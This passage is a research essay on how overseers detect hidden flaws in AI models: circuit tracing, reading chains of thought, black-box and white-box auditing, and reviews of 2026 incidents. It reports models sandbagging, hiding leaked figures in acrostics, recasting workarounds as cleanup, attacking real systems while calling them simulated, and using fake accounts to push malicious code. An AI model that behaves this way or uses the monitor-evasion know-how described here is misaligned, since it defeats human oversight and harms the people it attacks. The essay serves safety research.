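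Such guarantees have mathematical limits. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) proves that understanding circuits is computationally hard even without practical obstacles, and that the task is inapproximable, meaning roughly that no efficient method can guarantee even a nearly correct answer. Vilas and colleagues also warn that explanations at the finest level of detail may be infeasible for large models.

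Hardness results of this kind usually concern the worst case, so they don't show that the circuits in a trained language model are hard to find. A monitor also doesn't need the smallest circuit, only one that separates flawed cases from sound ones better than chance. But the results do weaken the case for relying on circuits as a last resort. An overseer turns to circuits when a model's flaw may be hidden at every other level, and there is little reason to assume that the circuit for such a flaw will be easy to find.

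In practice, much of the work is preparation or has to be done by hand. A cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of computing power to train, and each model needs its own. The pruned graphs often still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and no automatic method that Ameisen and colleagues tried could do all the grouping. Researchers disagree about whether to keep pursuing such detailed explanations or settle for less demanding tools.

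Reading the model's own neurons would avoid the need to train a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did substantially worse than either kind of transcoder, both at reproducing the model's computation with few active parts and on automated interpretability scores. But they tested only one simple approach, which sets all but the most active neurons to zero, and they say graphs built from neurons can still produce useful insights.

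For now, circuits are better suited to testing for a suspected flaw than to searching for unknown ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses and then checking them with methods that may require more resources, as they did with the rigged calculator. An overseer who follows this advice will build graphs only for runs that already look suspicious at another level, and so will have no graph of a flaw that raises no suspicion there.

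## Flaws that show, or fail to show, in written reasoning

Few overseers have the resources to trace circuits, but almost anyone can read a chain of thought, and a second language model can read one for every run. However, a chain of thought can misdescribe the model's computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described carrying a 1 in an addition when it had not done so. The convenience of reading the text still encourages people to treat it as a view of the computation. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 survey, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, which found that roughly a quarter of recent papers on chains of thought treated them as evidence that a model is interpretable.

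### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Li and colleagues distinguish four properties of written reasoning and the behaviour behind it. Evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence of another.

| Property | Question | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Can an observer see any record of the reasoning? | The company shows only a summary, or nothing |
| Faithfulness | Does the text reflect the computation behind the answer? | The model describes a method it did not use |
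| Monitorability | Can a given monitor detect the flaw from the text or answer? | The evidence is there, but the monitor misjudges it |
| Localizability | Can researchers isolate a compact part of the model that controls the behaviour? | The computation is spread out, or the method misses it |

A written reasoning step is faithful only if the model's activations encode its content and that encoding influences the output. Monitorability doesn't require this, because a monitor may notice that an invented justification is suspiciously weak without knowing the real cause of the answer. Faithful reasoning may still not be monitorable. For example, a model might honestly write out an expert argument containing a subtle mistake that a non-expert monitor would miss.

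Li and colleagues divide access to a model's reasoning into four tiers: the model's internal computation, the raw reasoning, a processed version such as a company's summary, and the explanation in the user interface. Each step away from the computation can remove something a monitor needs. A summary may leave out the hesitations and changes of mind that would have shown how unsure the model was, and may make the argument look more coherent than it was. Summaries can also be missing altogether. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September 2026, includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). On long simulated cyberattacks, AISI did not receive up to 80% of the reasoning summaries it should have.

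### A jury that had the right answer

In a study of code security, Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-14B, a small open reasoning model, 200 programming tasks. It had to decide whether the code had a vulnerability, what type it was and whether an attacker could exploit it. They then fed the model's own text back to it and trained linear probes on the activations to detect whether the text contained a particular step, such as identifying a vulnerability or tracing the flow of data. The probes had AUCs between 0.84 and 0.98.

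A classifier that read only the words did about as well as the probes. This was expected, because the model was reading the text at the time and its activations necessarily carried information about it. In 170 of the 200 cases, the text was only the explanation that followed the reasoning, because the software that prepared the data discarded everything before the end of the reasoning. The probe results are therefore very weak evidence about faithfulness.

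An intervention gives somewhat better evidence. The researchers took the direction for "identifies a vulnerability" and held the activations along it at their average value while the model wrote new responses. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions. The identification step disappeared from 13 of the 27 responses that had contained it. The direction seems to affect the answer, but the p-values were marginal (0.051 and 0.034) and not corrected for multiple tests. In 23 of the 59 cases, the scoring program couldn't extract a verdict from both responses, so it could not have detected a change.

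Li and colleagues then tested whether a jury of three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1, could judge the analyses. Each juror saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer, and a majority vote on each question determined whether the analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. On 59 held-out tasks, the jury matched the human label 42% of the time, while labeling every analysis correct would have matched it 53% of the time.

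In one case, DeepSeek-14B wrote that null characters inside a string would make a program set aside too little memory for two copies of the string, causing an overflow. The functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character, so this overflow can't happen. The jury accepted the analysis, but both human reviewers rejected it.

The record apparently contained the evidence needed to judge the analyses. An independent expert who saw exactly what the jury had seen agreed moderately with the original labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The jury's agreement with either the expert or the original labeler was about 0.15. Li and colleagues conclude that a monitor's failure does not show that the reasoning was unfaithful, since the monitor may be bad at the task.

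However, the main measure, exact match, makes the jury look worse than it was, because it requires the jury to distinguish "incorrect" from "partially correct". An overseer may only need to know that something is wrong. The published counts allow a simpler comparison, in which any analysis that people judged less than fully correct counts as flawed and any jury label other than "correct" counts as an alarm.

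| Model whose analyses the jury read | Alarms among flawed analyses | Alarms among sound analyses | Advantage | Exact accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-14B | 25 of 28 | 17 of 31 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 of 19 | 13 of 35 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 16 of 22 | 14 of 36 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

By this measure, the jury did distinguish flawed analyses from sound ones, but it raised many false alarms. Its typical mistake was to understate how wrong an analysis was, and it called 27 of the 34 incorrect analyses partially correct. When the researchers required quoted code as evidence for every claim, the jury became too strict and accepted almost nothing. They had also deliberately overrepresented cases that monitors get wrong, so the jury would probably do better on an ordinary sample. It could serve for rough screening,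 but it isn't reliable enough to judge a single analysis. Li and colleagues expect newer models to make better monitors.

### The professor's wrong answer

Li and colleagues' other study is about a monitor that succeeded. They added a sentence to 398 multiple-choice questions saying that a Stanford professor believed a particular wrong answer. DeepSeek-14B chose the professor's answer 112 times. It had answered 48 of those questions correctly without the added sentence, so the sentence plausibly caused those mistakes. The model was less easily swayed when the same wrong answer was presented as the user's own opinion.

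GPT-5.4 was given the question, the reasoning, the final answer and the answer key for 22 cases, in half of which the model had been swayed by the professor's answer. It classified all 22 correctly, but a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, because every swayed case ended with the professor's answer and every other case ended with the correct one. This flaw was therefore detectable from behaviour, and the test can't show whether reading the reasoning helped.

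Flagging every trace that mentions the professor would have been a poor way to detect swayed answers, because a model can consider an expert's opinion and reject it. Of 30 traces with a clear label, 22 (73%) mentioned the professor. Only nine of the 30 came from swayed answers, so at least 13 of the 21 traces from unswayed answers must have mentioned the professor too.

The researchers also looked for the cause inside the model with activation patching, which is a kind of interchange intervention. They copied activations from the run without the professor into the run with the professor and measured how far the original preference for the correct answer came back. If *m* is the margin by which the model's score for the correct answer exceeds its score for the professor's answer, the restoration is

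*R* = (*m* after patching − *m* with the professor) / (*m* without the professor − *m* with the professor).

If the margin is 4 without the professor, −2 with the professor and 1 after patching, then *R* = (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch has restored half of the lost margin. Patching a site that carries the professor's influence should restore more of the lost margin in swayed cases than in unswayed ones.

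Seven versions of this test failed to isolate such a site. A scan of six layers and the last 24 token positions produced some promising candidates, but they failed when the researchers patched them jointly or tried them on cases outside the scan. Li and colleagues leave open whether the influence is spread through the network or their methods were too limited to find it.

Another possibility is that the influence reached the final answer through the written reasoning. The scan covered only the end of the input, after the model had written that reasoning. If hundreds of words of text already argued for the professor's answer, changing the activations at one late position could hardly undo their influence. Editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes would test this, and Li and colleagues recommend such edits as a next step.

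They propose that anyone who makes a claim about written reasoning should list every link the claim depends on, from computation to text to answer to monitor, and state whether they have evidence for each one or are only assuming it. Based on their results, a university could use the monitor to flag swayed answers in cases like these, but it should not show students the reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer.

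### Cheating that shows in the reasoning

The best evidence for reading a model's reasoning comes from reward hacking. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied a reasoning model that OpenAI was training on programming tasks. The model had found ways to cheat, such as making a program quit before the tests could fail. GPT-4o, a less capable model used as the monitor, caught 60% of the cheating when it saw only the code and commands, and 95% when it could also read the reasoning.

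In many cases, the weaker model detected the cheat in the code only when it could also read the stronger model's written plan. This helps overseers, who may have to monitor models more capable than any monitor they trust. But when the researchers penalised written plans to cheat during training, the stronger model learned to keep cheating without writing down its intention.

### Hints that the models did not mention

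In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. In this research, done at Anthropic, they added hints to exam questions, some right and others deliberately wrong. They then took the cases where a model had used the hint and checked whether its reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

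More training in reasoning helped at first, but the gains soon stopped. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, the share of hints mentioned levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and 20% on GPQA. When models learned to exploit a flaw in the scoring, they disclosed this in fewer than 2% of cases.

This figure differs from the 95% that Baker and colleagues report, though both concern reward hacking, partly because the studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues tested faithfulness by counting how often the model disclosed the exploit, while Baker and colleagues counted how often a monitor that could also see the code caught the cheating. The tasks also differed in difficulty. Picking the answer that the prompt has marked takes no planning, but to sabotage a set of software tests, a model has to find out how the tests run and decide what to change,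 and it tends to do this in writing.

### When a task requires written reasoning

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that a model's written reasoning can be very informative about what the model is doing even when it is not a complete or faithful account. METR repeated the hint test with clues that a model could use only after working something out. The models nearly always wrote out this work, which revealed that they had used the clue.

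A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do before producing the next token. In a longer calculation, it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. A monitor who reads the text sees those results because the model depends on them.

In one test, OpenAI gave Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary programming work together with a secret maths problem, and told them to hide the numerical answer in their code without a monitor noticing. The problems were hard enough that Astra normally wrote between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve one. Neither model solved them undetected. Astra found the answers, but a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions always detected the stray mathematics. The monitor had been told to look for an irrelevant maths problem, which made detection easier.

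The same argument does not apply to flaws that take little reasoning. A model can mark down a loan applicant because of her religion without mentioning religion in its written reasoning, as Claude Sonnet 4 usually did when religion changed its decision. Readers can therefore check less of a model's behaviour when the model can do more without writing out its reasoning.

The amount of reasoning that models can do without writing it down has grown quickly. AISI measured how long a person would need to solve the competition maths problems that models solve half the time with no written reasoning. The figure was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. AISI warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. OpenAI reports a similar increase in its own tests. It has no plans to let users switch off Astra's written reasoning, but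 Astra already leaves it empty or nearly empty more often than Sol does.

### What GPT-6 Astra leaves out

OpenAI concludes that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. In its main set of evaluations, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. The monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. The score rewards catching flawed cases and not flagging sound ones.

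Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning, and so did monitors that saw everything. Most of the gap arises because Astra writes less. When OpenAI compared equally long stretches of reasoning, the gap closed on several tasks but remained on others. In one test on health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical argument.

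Astra's final answers in that test mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor reading the output could find what was missing from the reasoning. Monitors that saw only actions also did better on Astra overall, though not always for reassuring reasons. When both models had to smuggle out confidential figures, Sol hid them in acrostics, captions and image data, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments. Astra scored higher on monitorability because it was worse at hiding the figures, and OpenAI found no sign that it was trying less hard.

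Reasoning can also include the relevant fact but describe it misleadingly. On programming tasks impossible to complete honestly, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same workaround as ordinary code cleanup. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 worked hard to get a malicious package onto PyPI, the site that supplies most Python software. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. A monitor that accepted this claim would have treated a real attack as an exercise. The text alone doesn't show whether the model's activations represented the situation as a simulation or whether the model used the claim to justify what it was going to do anyway.

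### Control over the reasoning

A model that can control what it writes in its reasoning could use that control to mislead a monitor. OpenAI measures this ability with harmless instructions, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lowercase. In one example, the model had to answer a trivia question without thinking about it in its written reasoning. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. The reasoning of GPT-5.5, an older model, went back and forth on whether to comply and included its candidate answer.

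| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows an instruction about its own reasoning, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows an instruction about its own reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate errors that a monitor of the reasoning catches when the model has instructions to hide them (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | below 11% |

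The last row concerns sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI told both models to sandbag on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When told to avoid detection, Sol still revealed the sandbagging in its reasoning almost every time, while Astra usually did not. On a set of programming tasks with the same instruction, the monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging.

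Sandbagging is difficult for any monitor to detect because a deliberate wrong answer looks just like an honest mistake and takes hardly any reasoning to produce. Detection also depends heavily on which monitor is used. OpenAI's general monitor, the first layer of the system it uses in production, was given the reasoning and the answers but caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on the multiple-choice questions, even when the models had no instruction to hide it. Sol's reasoning did contain enough evidence for a monitor built to look for sandbagging to detect it.

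These results show what Astra can do when told to, not what it does unprompted. One experiment comes closer to testing its unprompted behavior. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy server and examined the successful attacks. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught all of them. It caught substantially fewer when a message told Astra that such a monitor was watching, although nobody had asked Astra to evade it. Astra wrote much less in this condition, and some successful attacks had no written reasoning. A monitor with access to the actions still caught every attack because the attacks were so blatant.

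OpenAI has not found the cause, but it is fairly confident that its training put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, so the mechanism that Baker and colleagues demonstrated is probably not responsible. The ability to control the reasoning grew during reinforcement learning and correlates with the ability to solve problems without writing. If the two have a common cause, more capable models may become harder to read even if developers never penalise what they write.

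### Fewer alarms or fewer flaws

A drop in monitorability makes other safety results harder to interpret. OpenAI replayed 54,218 programming tasks from its own staff with each model and had a monitor check the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. The monitor raised 73 serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra, and OpenAI presents the difference as evidence that Astra is better aligned.

The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and on what share of the misbehaviour the monitor catches. If that share was a little under half as large for Astra's serious misbehaviour as for Sol's, the two models would have seriously misbehaved equally often. The published figures don't include the monitor's catch rate on these tasks, so they can't rule this out.

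Tests that score the models' actions, regardless of what they wrote, suggest that at least some of the improvement is real. On a selection of very hard hacking problems, Sol made a substantial attack on an off-limits decoy in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. When a warning blocked them from finishing a task, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. But in AISI's own simulations of difficult security tests, where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, Astra went beyond its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. In some of those runs, it invented identities to get malicious code into open-source projects. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not yet tell whether this affected Astra's actions.

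## The same hidden flaw sought at several levels

The flaws described so far came from different models doing different tasks, so we can learn little from comparing them about which level an auditor should prefer. A fair comparison needs one flawed model, several auditors who see different records of it, and a known answer to check their findings against. Researchers can arrange this by planting the flaw themselves, creating what is called a model organism.

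The results may not carry over to flaws that arise on their own. Training that plants a flaw can leave unusually clear traces, as it may have done in the sleeper agents. The auditors also know that the model has a flaw. An overseer of an ordinary model doesn't know whether it has one, and so needs to know how often a method flags a sound model. An experiment with only flawed models measures the hit rate but not this false-alarm rate.

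### A model trained to please its grader

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. If the reward model gives high scores to answers with odd features, the language model may learn to produce those features. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a model with this flaw for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

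They invented 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on documents that presented them as real biases of reward models. They then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and kept five back as a test. The model also acted on those five, although nobody had rewarded it for that. This suggests that it had learned a general objective, to get high scores from reward models, and not just 47 separate habits. Finally, they trained it to conceal the objective when asked about it.

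An auditor could therefore partly succeed. Anyone reading the output can see chocolate in an unlikely recipe, but to find the objective, the auditor has to work out what the chocolate has in common with dozens of other habits that seem unrelated.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the flaw was. Three could examine its internals and search its training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and data searches. The fourth team, which had only black-box access and no training data, did not find the objective.

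Four teams are too few to support a strong conclusion. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the black-box team. That team also lacked both the internals and the data, so its failure doesn't show which of them it needed.

### Training data as a further level

Training data describes what produced the model, while the other levels describe what the model does. In principle, it can be the fullest record. Someone who had the data, the code and the random numbers used in training could rerun it to get the weights, then compute everything else from those. By the data-processing argument, an unlimited monitor of this record would do at least as well as an unlimited monitor of the activations.

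In practice, auditors search the data for suspicious text, which works well when somebody has written the flaw down. This was true of the model that Marks and colleagues built, whose training documents described the biases in plain English.

Flaws that arise by accident rarely come with such documents. After several incidents in 2026, Anthropic searched its production models and training data, back to the Claude 4 series, for the source of a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence. It found examples in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but they didn't become more common during training, and it could not identify a root cause. Researchers did find out why Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, but they already had a specific kind of faulty example in mind when they searched.

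### The rerun with auditing agents

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had language models do the same kind of audit instead of human teams. An auditing agent is a language model that investigates another model over many steps, using tools the researchers provide. Researchers can run the same agent repeatedly and change only its tools, which isn't possible with human teams because they learn the answer the first time.

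Agents with NLAs found the root cause more effectively than agents with the baseline tools, and they could do so without access to the training data that had caused the flaw. The NLA had not been trained on that data either, which matters because an NLA trained on documents about reward-model biases might simply have learned to repeat them.

Sparse autoencoders revealed individual biases, such as the chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that united them. They probably had a feature for chocolate but may have had none for "things reward models are supposed to like", since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the features have unpredictable gaps in coverage. A reading at a later layer did not reveal that idea either.

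Searching the pretraining data also worked well on its own, so a company that holds the data may not need NLAs to find this flaw. NLAs would help most when an auditor has the weights but not the data, which is usually the case for outsiders studying an open-weight model. Anthropic has released an open-source replication of the flawed model, so outsiders can try this themselves.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

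A tool that works on one model organism may fail on another, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of them in *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 behaviours that direct questioning does not reveal. Some, like flattery and self-promotion, appear in ordinary answers, while others, like opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, may appear only in particular contexts.

All 56 models started as Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, playing a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. There are four models for each of 14 behaviours, one for each combination of two ways to teach the behaviour and two ways to stop the model confessing to it. Some models learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The models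 often confessed readily at this stage, so the researchers trained them to stop, either by fine-tuning on cleaned-up answers or with a method called KTO, which also penalises the original confessions.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could write up to 25,000 tokens during an investigation and then had to make ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The auditor did 16 runs on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

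The auditor could always chat with the model. Most of the added black-box tools change how the model receives its prompt. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In text completion, the model continues raw text without the chat format. Each of these also came in a scaffolded version, in which a helper model generated many varied prompts and the auditor received all the results.

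| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, a program that runs test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | Black-box | 51.6% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | Black-box | 58.0% |
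| Steering the activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Honesty steering was the worst of the white-box tools. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. The same was true of the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations directly into likely next words. The two best white-box tools were an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and steering with a direction derived from confessions. Each beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours.

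How the researchers planted the flaw mattered at least as much as the tool. On models trained on documents, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs after ordinary fine-tuning against confession and 82.6% after KTO. Since its overall average was 58.0%, its average on conversation-trained models must have been only about 31%. White-box tools also helped more on document-trained models. With ordinary fine-tuning, they raised average success on those models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but success on the corresponding conversation-trained models stayed at about 34%. Tools that helped elsewhere often made the agent do worse on harder targets.

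The averages also hide large differences between behaviours. Petri lowered the overall success rate, but the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri, compared with 17 with chat alone. It identified a planted concern with animal welfare less often with Petri (37 runs) than with chat alone (60).

### The level or the auditor?

Black-box tools performed best on AuditBench, but this may not mean that a model's behaviour contains more information about its flaws than its activations do. Detectability is defined by the best monitor in a class, and the only auditor used here was Haiku 4.5.

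The honesty steering result is the clearest sign that the scores depend on the agent's skill. Every agent kept its ordinary chat access when it received the new tool. An ideal auditor would ignore a useless tool, so extra access could never hurt it. With honesty steering, Haiku's success rate fell by 13 percentage points, which must mean that it wasted effort on the tool or was misled by its output. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which some tools surfaced good evidence when tested alone but did not help the agent. The agent used them too little, failed to separate signal from noise, or never turned the evidence into a hypothesis.

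The scaffolding results support the same conclusion. Success with text completion rose from about 35% to 58% when a helper model wrote the prompts, although the kind of access stayed the same. This gain of about 23 points came from better use of one level, and it was more than three times the average gain from white-box tools on the models that suited them.

But skill can't explain everything, because the tools also worked from different inputs. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle all read activations from the same 50 generic prompts. If a model is disloyal only when the conversation turns to one country, its activations on those prompts may contain no sign of it for any tool to find. The scaffolded tools, however, ran on varied prompts that the agent could shape with hints. A fairer test of the levels would use activations from those varied prompts.

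The planting method probably also contributes to the high scores on document-trained models. Training on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4's behaviour prepares a model well for text completion, where it has to continue another such document. A model with an accidental flaw has usually seen no such documents, so the 31% may be a better guide to how well this tool would work on it, though possibly neither figure is a good one.

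AuditBench also sets an easier task than the NLA experiment did. Its agents had to name a behaviour, which has to show up in the output eventually. The agents in the NLA experiment had to find the cause behind many behaviours, and that cause may never be stated in the output. Black-box tools doing best on AuditBench is therefore consistent with NLAs, which came out three months later, doing best in the NLA experiment.

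### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

Real cases from the summer of 2026 fit this division. People used records of the models' actions to find out what the models had done, then examined the other levels to learn why.

After OpenAI models got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. In all three, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on.

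That search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January. Anyone reading those transcripts could have seen the evidence. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents again, but nothing else as severe.

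The four incidents consisted of only seven runs. When flaws are this rare, the first pass has to take little compute and the second has to be very accurate. A reviewer that wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a thousand would have produced about 9,200 false alarms. A web address in a log is a good starting point because a simple program can find it, regardless of what the model wrote about its intentions.

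UK AISI discovered its own incident from even cruder evidence, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute had run one exercise 122 times with various models, and in 10 runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It later scanned around 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

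### Why Mythos 5 kept calling the internet a simulation

In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents to honest mistakes, because the models had regularly written that the real internet was part of a simulation. It later withdrew this explanation and now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements about them.

The worst of the four was Mythos 5's attack through PyPI. Fifteen outside systems installed the malicious package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security vendor's live database. In its written reasoning, the model described the results of its actions as part of a simulation 72% of the time and otherwise mostly didn't address whether they were real. It clearly took a result as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%. When Anthropic showed the same results one at a time to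 fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% to be from real systems. So the model could recognise the evidence but seldom did so during the task.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers just after it committed to the plan, but in almost none by the time it published the package. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%.

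Anthropic then edited the transcript to test whether the model's stated belief affected its actions. Stronger evidence of a real network, placed just before the decision to upload the package, raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed near 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of runs.

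I think this result is the best evidence in the assessment because it separates the model's words from its choices.

 The experiment has limits, since Anthropic replayed only a few turns at a time and the earlier misbehaviour was already in the transcript.

Internal readings added less. Anthropic searched the NLA descriptions at 234 actions where the model had called its environment simulated. At 44 of them (19%), the descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. A second tool, which compares an activation with the average activation before a given word, found words of doubt such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, against 8.2% in a matched control. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own. A description mentioning a "real Stripe Checkout page", for example, may mean only that the page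 loaded properly.

Among 2,430 answers to follow-up questions in which the model insisted that everything was simulated and harmless, the NLAs also consistently described 103 as rationalisations. But the model was writing an argument for carrying on, so an NLA description such as "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe the text. Anthropic found similar signals in 10 of 210 answers from an unreleased research model, and none in answers where that model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. The absence of signals in those answers is weak evidence if there were only a few of them. At a rate of 10 in 210, 15 answers would produce fewer than one signal on average.

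Claude Opus 4.7 had a different problem, which was plain in its written reasoning. It wrote that its target was a real company's website but attacked it anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. Tests with edited transcripts confirmed what this reasoning suggested. Adding more evidence that the company was real made no difference, but adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of runs in which the model touched the site from about 69% to 23%, and adding a direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

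Anthropic has since made reading a model's internal states a routine part of its audits. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores whether an internal state is connected to something the model did. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored high on evaluation awareness. cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

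### What each level added in the AISI incident

Internet access was deliberately enabled in the AISI exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious one, the model submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

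The model described its methods quite openly in its written reasoning. When a user of the site identified the malware, the model arranged more fake endorsements. The Record, citing AISI's summary of the reasoning, reports that the model timed them to look like independent feedback. But in the same reasoning, the model referred to the people it was deceiving as "personas", so a reader could learn how the attack worked and still be misled about whom it targeted.

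Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, compared what the model did with what it said when questioned. Agents on long tasks regularly replace their history with a summary and continue from it. The AISI researchers created one of these summaries from just before the malicious submission and inserted as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. Starting from the same summary, they either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

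After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. An overseer who had only questioned the model would have concluded that it understood the limits and would respect them.

Five of the other six models tested showed the same gap, though for some the gap depended on the exact question. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it more often considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. That suspicion may partly explain its good behaviour.

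Reading the reasoning for signs of concern would have missed many attacks. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attack runs contained any explicit thought about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Carelessness alone should produce some errors in the other direction, although valid reasons are also easier to find for a true conclusion.

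All of these follow-up experiments were simulations, so a model that wrote "this is simulated" was right. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. They recommend that evaluators count harmful actions as important evidence of a flaw even when the model writes that nothing is real.

Automated monitors can make the mistake that Anthropic made in July. When Anthropic tested its new offline monitors of written reasoning on its three main incidents, the monitors caught two but would have missed the PyPI attack, because they treated the model's claim that it was in a simulation as true. The classifiers that block hacking in Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three, but they were switched off at the time, as is standard in tests that require a model to hack.

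## Whether a flaw can escape every level a monitor has

Every flaw described so far was detected at some level, because nobody can document an undetected flaw. Whether a flaw could escape every level is therefore mostly a theoretical question, and most of the theory concerns backdoors.

### Three senses of "undetectable"

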